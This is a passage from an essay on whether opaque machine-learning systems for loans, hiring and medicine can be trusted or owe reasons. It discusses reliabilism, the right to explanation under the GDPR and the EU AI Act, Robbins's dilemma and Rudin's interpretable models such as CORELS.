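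Experts could reach this verdict without knowing how the network worked, because its only input was a photograph of a face. Whether it relied on mouth shape or the distance between the eyes, the result would be a poor reason to call someone a criminal. The chest X-ray networks discussed earlier were harder to judge, because an expert would have approved of an X-ray as the input. Researchers had to investigate what those networks were using before they discovered the reliance on the left and right markers, though poor results elsewhere could have warned them that something was wrong.

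An expert can sometimes reject a system from its inputs alone. But if the inputs include both good and bad grounds for a decision, as when a loan model receives both debts and postcodes, she needs to know which of them the system used. Durán wants his indicators to be external to the algorithm, but some of them depend on knowing how it works. For example, he counts BenevolentAI's knowledge graph in favour of the system's reliability, and also uses it as an example of how to make an algorithm transparent. In a footnote, he allows that a defender of post hoc explanations could use them to argue that the face classifier ignored scientifically relevant features.

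The indicators help a checker who has no known answers. The bank can ask whether its developers tested the code, whether the repayment records contain errors and whether economists find the model's assumptions reasonable. However, these are signs of reliability only because people have learned from other cases that careless testing and bad data lead to wrong results. They can reasonably expect the same of a loan model. It is harder to say which practices lead to correct rankings of job candidates, since nobody has ever had a set of correct rankings to learn from.

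On Durán's modest notion of truth, an output need only be adequate for the purpose at hand. That doesn't help the hiring committee, whose members disagree about the purpose. His social indicators do at least allow for such disagreement. His example is a medical system that has to define "health". It could define health by normal biological measurements, but a community that considers blood transfusions harmful would regard someone who had received one as unhealthy. Once developers have coded a definition, the system applies it to everyone.

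Even a long list of favourable indicators does not yield an error rate. The bank might have good reason to think its model is better than a carelessly built one and still not know whether 70 or 95 per cent of the model's refusals are correct.

### From a reliable output to a good decision

Schmidt and Blatt accept much of computational reliabilism but argue that it locates reliability in the wrong place, because the process that leads to a belief includes the person who reads the output. Suppose a robot's camera identifies an object and the screen displays "door, 100%". A new user may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

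They apply this to a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may have other sources. Gamma rays can also hide alpha or beta radiation on the map. An officer who doesn't know this could form false beliefs from the map even when it works as intended.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the standard for reliability should rise with the moral stakes. They adapt a well-known example in which you want to deposit a cheque on Friday, but the queue is long and you remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would cost you a small fine, your memory may be good enough for you to know the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, you ought to check. It is hard to deny that stakes affect how much evidence someone should have before acting, though some philosophers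 deny that they affect knowledge in this way. A high success rate may also not be enough if the few errors are disastrous, a problem that Durán credits to Humphreys.

Requiring greater reliability when the stakes are higher makes reliabilism more sensible, but harder to apply when the correct answers are unknown. If a decision requires 99 per cent accuracy, evidence that cannot distinguish 70 per cent accuracy from 95 per cent will not show that a system meets the standard.

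Most users cannot assess a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent institutions to certify both the system and its users' training. The certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts and how they interact, the developers' important design choices, and the problems the developers expect and have tried to address. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliabilism cannot avoid every demand for transparency. A construction model might still miss a fault like the X-ray markers, because it describes what developers built, and the network learned to use the markers on its own. Certifiers could catch more faults by running something like a clinical trial, which Schmidt and Blatt also recommend, but they would then need outcomes to check the system against.

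Even a justified belief does not settle what someone should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that correctly detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. They cannot decide which risk to take from the algorithm's reliability alone.

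Buijsman uses the gap between outputs and decisions to argue against reliabilism. He accepts the reliabilists' aim of better outcomes, but argues that an accurate system may not produce them, because people usually make the final decision and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In one experiment he cites, a program that was right 86 per cent of the time failed to improve people's judgements of whether hotel reviews were fake, mostly because they kept their own answers when the program's differed.

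Buijsman also argues that mistakes are harder to correct when the reasons for them are unknown. A refused applicant may agree with every fact in her file and still think the bank reasoned badly from them, but she can't contest its reasoning if nobody can tell her what it was. Developers find it harder to prevent a mistake from recurring if they don't know why it happened. Buijsman admits that knowing the cause might not be enough, since developers have few ways to change a network's behaviour other than retraining it.

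The case against relying on accuracy alone is stronger than Buijsman's case that explanations would help. He acknowledges that common explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions in most experiments. He thinks this is because the methods fail to make the systems understandable, and he cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task did better. He concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. He proposes that what matters is whether people can explain the final decision, which they may be able to do even if an opaque system helped with part of the work.

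His evidence about human judgement also comes from tasks with known answers. The researchers could tell that the program hadn't helped only because they knew which reviews were fake. Without known answers, nobody can measure the accuracy of the system or the quality of the decisions. People can still correct some errors, however. A loan applicant can prove that the bank has recorded someone else's debt as hers, even if nobody will ever know whether she would have repaid the loan.

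### Whether human experts do any better

Defenders of opaque systems often reply that human experts are opaque too. A doctor may decide how a patient's age and other illnesses affect a treatment using associations she could not put into words, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. If people accept her judgement, it seems unfair to reject a more accurate machine because it cannot explain its decisions. John Zerilli and his co-authors made this argument in 2019. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli and his co-authors reject the assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than people ordinarily have to be and that others can effectively inspect human decisions.

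Psychologists have found that people can be badly mistaken about why they made a choice. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment that they had presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 people which pair was of the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

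The shoppers' rationales were unfaithful, but the experiment does not show how often experts make the same mistake. The stockings were identical, so any reason a shopper gave for judging one pair better had to be wrong. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses has real differences to point to, and colleagues who may question her account. Still, the experiment shows that a person can sincerely give a false explanation, and that asking again may not reveal the true one.

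In response to the charge of a double standard, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh accept that there is one and defend it, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in some situations, including some in automated transport. Uwe Peters argues instead that human reasons are worth more than the comparison suggests, because people who give a reason for a decision often go on to behave in a way that fits it. A committee member who says she rejected a candidate for publishing too little will feel some pressure to apply the same test to the next one, and her colleagues can complain if she doesn't. Her statement may therefore be a fair guide to her later decisions even if it was a poor account of the first. A program that produces explanations for a separate model does not make that model behave consistently with them.

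One can also look for the reasons behind a human decision outside the person who made it. Doctors learn professional norms during their training, and those norms can explain why a doctor admitted a patient even if she explains it badly herself. This works best for routine decisions. It would not have revealed that position influenced the shoppers, and norms can hide prejudices that a whole profession shares.

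Buijsman makes the more modest point that other people can judge an imperfect explanation and decide whether they agree with it. That is true, but they are judging a justification, which may not be the real reason for the decision. A manager could agree that an applicant's debts justify refusing her a loan and never learn that the loan officer had objected to her accent.

The comparison with people is most persuasive when the correct answers are known. If a classifier and a dermatologist examine the same moles, a clinic can count their mistakes, and it matters less that neither can fully explain its judgement. When the answers are unknown, people's opacity doesn't justify trusting the machine, and may justify trusting both less.

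A machine is in some ways easier to examine than a person. A bank can give its model the same application twice with only the postcode changed, whereas a loan officer would probably recognise it the second time. But a bank with twenty loan officers has twenty sets of habits, which may partly offset one another. If the bank replaces them all with one model, any mistake in the model's reasoning affects every applicant to whom that mistake applies.

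## The view that reasons are owed to the people affected

Several philosophers argue that even if a bank's model never made a mistake, the bank would owe the people it refused reasons for the decision. In their view, people need these reasons in order to deal with institutions that have power over their lives. That need doesn't depend on whether anyone can measure the institutions' accuracy, so the duty would also cover decisions that nobody can ever check against a correct outcome.

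### Informed self-advocacy

In 2009, to improve its schools, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poor teachers, some of whom it then fired. The model was complex, its details were secret, and the fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain what had happened. One of their colleagues, Sarah Bax, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) compares such cases to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. He is unable to obey rules he doesn't know or to show that the court has made a mistake.

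Her premise is that people have a strong interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to put their interests to decision-makers and pursue their goals under the rules. This interest is partly forward-looking, since someone who wants a mortgage in three years needs to know what the bank looks for so that she can prepare. It is also backward-looking, since she needs to be able to challenge a mistaken or unfair refusal. The first part depends on the second, because saving for three years makes little sense if the bank might confuse her with another customer and she couldn't get the mistake corrected.

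On Vredenburgh's account, an interest alone does not create a right. A right limits what decision-makers may do, and it must protect a weighty interest better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden. She thinks the interest in self-advocacy is weighty enough wherever an institution is hierarchical and people cannot realistically avoid it, which includes private firms that control access to credit or work. Because only insiders know the rules, they can misuse them without anyone noticing.

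Vredenburgh argues that people need more than evidence that something has gone wrong. She gives the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The applications all included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal employment regulator. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they might learn that a test counted against them but still not know what the employer thought it measured, or whether it measured that well.

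The two parts of self-advocacy, planning and contesting decisions, need different explanations. To plan, a person needs a causal explanation, which gives the relevant rules and general facts about how people can satisfy them. To contest a decision, she needs a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for having it and applying it to her. Neither explanation has to reconstruct how the system reached a particular decision.

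Vredenburgh supports this last point with the example of an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It divided a person's yearly income evenly among the year's fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in one half of the year and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. The algorithm would calculate her income as 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and she might receive a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the algorithm had processed their own files.

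That worked because the method was simple enough to state in a sentence. For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests describing a simpler model that gives similar outputs. She also proposes free experts to help people use the description, as caseworkers help with welfare claims. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature they had forgotten.

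But a simpler model that matches the network for most applicants may still be wrong about the applicant who wants to complain. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may be too complex to describe well. She would forbid such a system if it imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, and the people affected cannot learn how to follow its rules. She allows looser explanations for benefits such as jobs, because a single employer's refusal usually matters less than a bank's, and because fair competition requires only that applicants understand the criteria equally well.

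### Power, autonomy and medical care

Seth Lazar outlines an argument about power in *New Draft*, a post by MINT Research. Automated systems help institutions decide which posts to remove or who should get a visa, which strengthens existing power and creates new kinds. Lazar argues that such power is generally permissible only if people exercise it through legitimate procedures and with proper authority. Reasonably competent members of the political community must also be able to tell that they do, which is impossible if nobody can explain the decisions. According to Buijsman, Lazar thinks the problem would remain even if the system produced the best possible results.

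Lazar requires an explanation for the public as well as for the person refused. It has to let both judge how an institution makes its decisions and what entitles it to make them. A bank could tell an applicant exactly how to improve her score and still leave the public unable to judge whether it was using its power properly.

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), Bram Vaassen argues that people can shape their lives according to their own goals and preferences only if they know what their prospects depend on. Opaque systems that make life-changing decisions deprive them of that knowledge, so Vaassen calls for causal explanations of those decisions. Such explanations may help people even when they cannot change the result. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Taylor gives the example of an insurer that rejects someone's request because of an existing illness. Once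 they know the reason, they can look for another insurer or vote for changes to the healthcare system.

Chan (2023) makes a similar argument about medicine. According to Buijsman's summary, he holds that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation if they are to treat patients effectively and respect their dignity and autonomy. Patients share in decisions about their care, and a patient who hears only that a model recommends surgery cannot weigh that advice against what matters to her. She needs the medical grounds for the recommendation, though not necessarily an account of how the treatment works, which doctors for decades could not give for aspirin. Sometimes she may need even less. If trials show that surgery raises her chance of surviving five years from 30 to 60 per cent, she can weigh that against a long recovery without knowing how the model selected her. Chan's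 argument is more persuasive when no such figures exist.

In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge base the right on trust. They argue that informed consent is not complete when a customer hands over her data, especially if a company later uses the data for another purpose.

### Objections to a general right

Taylor doubts that automated systems can give people the explanations these arguments require. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage and tells her that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. The bank might use loan history because it shows who borrows responsibly, or because it tends to go with being rich. She needs to know which reason applies to judge whether the refusal was fair, but Taylor thinks an algorithm may no more have reasons for its decisions than a cloud has reasons for raining.

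Vredenburgh addresses her demand to the institution, and the bank itself has reasons. It can say why it gave the model loan histories and why it considers them a fair basis for lending. But if training alone determined how much weight those histories get, the bank may have no reason to offer for that weight.

Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes, as Krishnan would when looking for discrimination. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well this would protect autonomy. A refused applicant cannot work out from a pattern of refusals what she should do next.

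Another objection is that the duty could make decisions worse. Cordasco and colleagues argue that an explanation helps with self-advocacy only if it is true and open to independent checking. They argue that such explanations conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended environments, where people have to discover the criteria for a good decision and cannot set them in advance. A hiring committee that had to give every candidate a reason she could check might start counting publications because it cannot prove promise. Cordasco and colleagues conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify detailed explanations in particular cases. If nobody can measure accuracy, nobody can show how much the explanations reduce it, but the committee could still hire the wrong people. According to MINT Research's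 summary, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg also oppose a general right to an explanation in *No right to an explanation* (2025), because they consider it often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

Explanations take time that people could spend on other work. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) find that society usually demands an explanation only when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect an error. The last condition is hard for people to meet when the system is opaque. A refused applicant sees only her own refusal, and may have no reason to suspect an error until someone explains the decision.

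### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree that people can be owed reasons but deny that these must be the reasons that produced the decision. They distinguish between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John thinks he may have a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result. This explains why he donated but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test and put nobody else at risk.

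A completely clear account of an algorithm can also fail to justify its decisions. Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm that manages a queue for organ transplants using accepted factors and sensible weights, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Everybody can understand this algorithm, and understanding it will make them trust it less.

Babic and colleagues model justification on the courts. When an American appeals court reviews a trial, it examines the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not try to find out what actually moved her. Someone could review an algorithm's decisions in the same way. Suppose Tom asks why he is 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. A justification would cover how badly he needs one, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he might live afterwards, compared with the other patients. It might also rule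 out any use of his race. Babic and colleagues want people to do this reasoning, because facts about what most people prefer do not settle what is right. They think LIME and SHAP would neither tell Tom what produced his ranking nor justify it, since these methods only approximate the model and do not reliably track moral considerations.

As with the asthma rule, people can assess such a justification without knowing the correct answer if they roughly agree on which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argued in a 2019 paper that anyone who already knows which considerations are acceptable has no need for machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which considerations should count without knowing how much weight to give each. For example, a law school could agree to consider only college grades and admission test scores, and use a model to find the combination that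 picks out the most talented students. But the model could learn that combination only from a record of which past students turned out to be talented.

The argument shows that explaining what caused a model's output may not justify that output. It is less successful in showing that the output can be justified without such an explanation. Tom's medical facts might support 57th place even if the algorithm had put him there because of his race. Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that an appeals court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Rawls's condition that someone must actually carry out a fair procedure also suggests that how a decision was reached matters.

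In their example of a flu outbreak, doctors treat the sickest patients first and later find that Black patients were four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The rule may still be a good one if the White patients were sicker, but it may not be if the doctors' measure of sickness missed serious illness in Black patients. The refusal figures are the same in both cases, so someone has to find out how the doctors assessed the patients and who was really ill.

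Babic and colleagues leave open exactly when institutions owe people a justification. They would not require one for each prediction in high-speed financial trading, but they think decisions about scarce medical care probably need one. In cases between these, people might have to apply for a justification, as they do for an appeal.

### Facts about the whole system

Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose a less demanding duty in *Transparency as design publicity* (2021). As described by Buijsman, who has made a similar proposal, the institution publishes the system's goals, how developers turned them into technical specifications, and how well the system meets them. A bank might publish the quantity that training was meant to maximise, the model's error rates and biases, and how well human oversight and appeals work. None of this requires understanding the network's inner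 workings. Applicants could use the information to object to the system or to plan their dealings with it.

Buijsman replies that the people affected would still struggle to challenge individual decisions. Suppose the model treats a woman's year of maternity leave as a year of unemployment. She could accept all of the bank's published figures, which might be excellent, and still not know that this was why it refused her. An appeal route would not help much if she couldn't say what had gone wrong. A system can make mistakes like this and still be good enough for the bank to keep using.

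Facts about a whole system are sometimes enough. In the Australian case, people could apply the income rule to themselves and see the error, which they cannot do with a neural network. The bank has no error rate to publish for its refusals, but it can still disclose its goals, the data it uses and its approval rates, so the proposal keeps some value when the correct answers are unknown.

### Keeping opaque tools out of the final decision

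Buijsman himself proposes that people must be able to explain the final decision but not every tool behind it, which allows some use of opaque systems. He advises against systems whose output is much the same as the decision, such as a credit score that a clerk merely turns into a refusal.

He gives three examples of better arrangements. One system helps doctors investigate suspected sepsis by proposing hypotheses and suggesting tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the same images independently, and either could send a woman for further tests. A health insurer lets software pay the claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help, so somebody can explain every rejection.

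A bank could copy the insurer. It might approve everyone who scores 0.5 or more and send an applicant with 0.43 to a loan officer who doesn't see the score. If the officer refuses her, he can tell her why and she can argue with him.

If the network gives lower scores to people from one district, more of them will have to face an officer. He will refuse some who would have received their loans automatically if they had lived elsewhere. He may have good reasons for each refusal, but his explanation would not reveal that the applicant's district affected the outcome.

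The insurer's arrangement is also less suited to decisions in which choosing some people means rejecting others. An insurer can pay every valid claim, and nobody needs to contest a payment. But a company whose software automatically shortlists ten of 200 job applicants has largely decided against the other 190.

### What European law gives a refused applicant

European law already gives people some rights to reasons. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Tech Policy Press) describes the relevant rules as safeguards for fair procedures as well as fair results. Suppose the applicant with a score of 0.43 lives in the European Union, and the bank's software refused her without anyone looking at her file.

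Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank may still make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented. The bank must then let her ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Taylor, discussing the same phrase in Article 13, points out that even the fact that an opaque algorithm made the decision is meaningful information of a sort.

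The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the credit firm had not given CK this information. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to disclose.

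The Court held that CK could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to CK's personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a firm claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

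So the bank could not satisfy the applicant by sending her the network's weights. It might have to tell her that her debts of 9,000 euros lowered her score the most, and that with debts of 5,000 she would have reached 0.5. This would help her plan, as Vredenburgh and Vaassen want, and she could complain if the debts belonged to somebody else. Because the Court referred to the principles *actually* applied, a plausible but unfaithful explanation should not be enough. The Court did not prescribe a technical method for finding those principles in an opaque network, and it did not clearly require the bank to defend its criteria, as a normative explanation would.

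The applicant's position is weaker if a loan officer made the final decision, because Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated. Adding an officer does not always let the bank avoid the rule. In December 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But if the officer seriously considered the case and used the score as one piece of evidence, the applicant may have to turn to the EU's AI Act.

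Article 86 of that Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make using output from certain high-risk systems, including most systems for assessing creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already give her this right. She can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the decision as well as the system, which is close to what Buijsman recommends.

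It is less clear when the applicant can start to use her right to an explanation. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force that July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring. Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, so one could argue that the right has applied since August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. Until December 2027, the applicant may have to argue that Article 86 applies before she gets an explanation.

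If the bank had copied the insurer, she might fall outside both laws. The officer would have refused her without seeing the score, so the bank could say that the decision was neither automated nor based on the system's output. He could give her his own reasons, but she might never learn that the bank had sent her to him because of a score.

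## The view that opaque models should not make decisions that need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that machine learning should not make any decision that needs an explanation. On this view, a bank that owes reasons to the applicants it refuses should stop letting its neural network refuse people, rather than try to extract reasons from the network. A person could make the decision instead, or a program whose rules people wrote.

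Robbins argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the harm it could do, not on who or what makes it. He would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. He would let a bank use an opaque model to flag card payments as possible fraud, since the customer can confirm that she made the payment. He also exempts the mole classifier, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy and even dermatologists find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like, but this reasoning does not account for the cancers that the classifier misses.

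When a decision does need an explanation, Robbins wants it to show which considerations contributed, so that the person using the system can accept or overrule the decision. A correct result isn't enough. A chess player might choose the best move only because it makes the board look balanced, and nobody should then rely on her advice about the next move. In the case of a loan, Robbins has the loan officer in mind more than the applicant. An applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income may not know whether that justifies a refusal, but someone with lending experience can judge.

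### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins calls his main argument a catch-22. It has three premises:

1. If a decision needs an explanation, someone must be able to judge whether the considerations behind it are acceptable.
2. Nobody can judge this without already knowing which considerations are acceptable for that kind of decision.
3. People who know which considerations are acceptable can program them into ordinary rules, so they don't need machine learning.

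It follows that machine learning is unsuitable for such a decision if nobody knows which considerations are acceptable, and unnecessary if somebody does.

Suppose a model explains one refusal by the applicant's height and the racial make-up of her neighbourhood, and explains an approval by low debts compared with savings and a high income compared with rent. A loan officer will reject the first explanation and accept the second. Robbins argues that if the officer can tell which explanation is acceptable, the bank could have written a program that uses only debts, savings, income and rent. He contrasts this with a model that paints modern pictures and explains every brushstroke. Painters have no agreed list of considerations that justify a brushstroke, so nobody could use the explanation as grounds for rejecting one.

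He concedes that explanations can suggest considerations nobody had thought of. If a diagnostic model relied on a specific eye colour, researchers could test whether that colour is associated with the disease and, if it was, add it to their own rules. They can run this test because they can find out who has the disease. A hiring committee whose model favours an unexpected trait has no comparable way to learn whether the trait makes someone a better candidate.

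In his 2025 paper, Robbins argues that post hoc explanations are especially unhelpful for decisions like hiring, where nobody can verify the result and people have to evaluate the considerations behind it. If a committee had decided without a computer, a reviewer would look at its scoring sheet, its members and its reasons for leaving out some criteria. A post hoc method such as SHAP only estimates how much each input mattered. Robbins compares this to asking an outside committee to work out what the hiring committee considered, using only the applications and the name of the winner. The outsiders never speak to the people who decided, so their account adds a new opaque process to the existing one.

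The comparison is a little unfair, because a model is easier to test than a committee. But Robbins also doubts that a correct list of criteria would be enough. When a committee member proposes a criterion, her colleagues can ask why it matters, and a list of important inputs does not include that reason. A model may also use combinations of inputs that act as proxies for race without anyone recognising them, since people use complex models to find patterns they could not have found themselves.

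### Judging reasons without being able to write the rules

The weakest premise is that people who can judge considerations could also program them. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that people are often good at judging decisions they could not write rules for. They can tell whether someone has identified a cat on the right basis, although defining a cat precisely enough for a program is very hard. They can also tell whether a driver decided for appropriate reasons, even if they cannot fully describe how they drive.

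The pneumonia case supports him. Doctors could reject the asthma rule at once, but they could not necessarily have written down how much each of 46 variables should change a patient's risk. Babic and colleagues' point about weights also applies to Robbins's own loan example. A loan officer may know that debt matters without knowing the exact level at which the bank should start refusing people, and a program has to be given that level.

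But Buijsman's examples are easier than the decisions at issue here. People mostly agree about what a cat is, and they have had plenty of practice judging cats and drivers in cases where the right answer was known. The hiring committee has not had that practice, and its members disagree about what should count. So the second premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that a checker must be able to recognise at least some considerations as acceptable or unacceptable.

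Buijsman's reply does not defeat the 2025 argument, which does not depend on people being able to write the rules. People need the reasons the model actually used, however good they are at judging reasons. This counts against opaque models but not against all machine learning, because some learned models are interpretable. Robbins sets interpretable models aside for most of the paper, but he ends by advising people to avoid opaque models wherever they require interpretability, and he no longer insists on rules written by hand.

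### Learning an interpretable model from data

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also distrusts post hoc explanations. She argues that a perfect explanation of an opaque model would make the model unnecessary, and that nobody can trust an explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time. She would still use machine learning, but would require the algorithm to produce a model that people can read.

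One of her examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
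4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for rule 1, but rule 2 applies, so the model predicts an arrest. If he were 24 with the same record, it would predict no arrest.

A judge can follow this list in a few seconds and object to it. The list predicts an arrest for every man of 19, even one with no record, but for a woman of 19 only if she has more than three prior offences. The judge can think this unfair without knowing whether a particular man will be arrested. She can also see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so she knows to consider that separately.

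CORELS chooses the list with the lowest total of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS relies on theorems that let it discard large groups of lists unseen. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

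Nobody had to know in advance that the risk changed at age 21 or 24, or after a third offence. An interpretable model like this avoids Robbins's dilemma because the algorithm finds the thresholds and people judge whether the considerations are acceptable.

The reasons for a longer model's decisions can still be short. Rudin describes a loan model that rejects anyone who meets at least one of several conditions, such as having four bad credit accounts, or a short credit history and one bad account. Even with hundreds of conditions, the bank could justify a refusal by showing the applicant one that she met. But if she met several, she might correct the problem the bank told her about and be refused again.

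### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

According to Rudin, the list for predicting arrests is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks got one entry in a hundred wrong, more than half of the forms would contain an error.

However, this comparison is weak evidence about whether interpretable models can match complex learned ones, because COMPAS is not a learned model. Experts designed it, and it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks that people could understand it if the owner published it.

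A 2018 competition provides a better test. The American credit-scoring company FICO released data on borrowers and asked entrants to build an opaque model that predicted who would default, and then to explain it. Rudin and several co-authors submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of model on these data. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2 per cent of the time, and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, 72.3 per cent. Logistic regression reached 73.1 per cent and an interpretable additive model 73.8 per cent. These gaps are smaller than the variation between test samples, so the interpretable models were no worse, though not clearly better. A single decision tree with only seven possible end points also scored about 72 per cent.

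Rudin and her colleagues explain such results by what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The *Rashomon set* contains all the models whose accuracy is close to that of the best one, and the argument that it is likely to include a simple model goes as follows:

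1. Some outcomes depend partly on chance. A careful borrower may lose her job and default, for example. The data then cannot show which of many models is best, so the Rashomon set is large.
2. For every complex model, there is a simple one that behaves almost identically. A short decision tree, for instance, can often approximate a much deeper one.
3. If the Rashomon set is large enough to include everything within a certain distance of some complex model, it also includes the simple model nearby. If it has room for four such regions that do not overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

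Chance also makes it easier for a model to learn accidents of its training data, which pushes developers towards simpler models anyway. The argument gives a reason to expect an accurate, simple model but does not guarantee one. Step 3 fails if no simple model behaves much like the complex one. Even when a good simple model exists, it may be hard for an algorithm to find.

The best interpretable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, because interpretable models are only some of all possible models. This is an argument for allowing opaque models, but the difference in accuracy may be small, and developers with limited and noisy data might not find the best model even if they were free to use any kind.

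Results on other tables of data are less favourable to interpretable models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares six methods on seven datasets using macro F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.782 and XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many trees, scored 0.815. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, although decision trees reached 0.932. On a third, decision trees scored 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638, but a neural network designed to be interpretable scored 0.634. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the data and on the interpretable method used.

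Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that many people see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because they test interpretable models that are too simple. In a linear model, risk has to rise or fall with age at a constant rate, whereas an additive model can show it falling and then levelling off. CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, chooses its branches by rules of thumb and may miss the best tree. She thinks additive models and properly optimised trees are good enough for most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes.

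Interpretable models take more work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and finds that those designed to keep the model small take significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra work for high-stakes decisions because a flawed model would be worse.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

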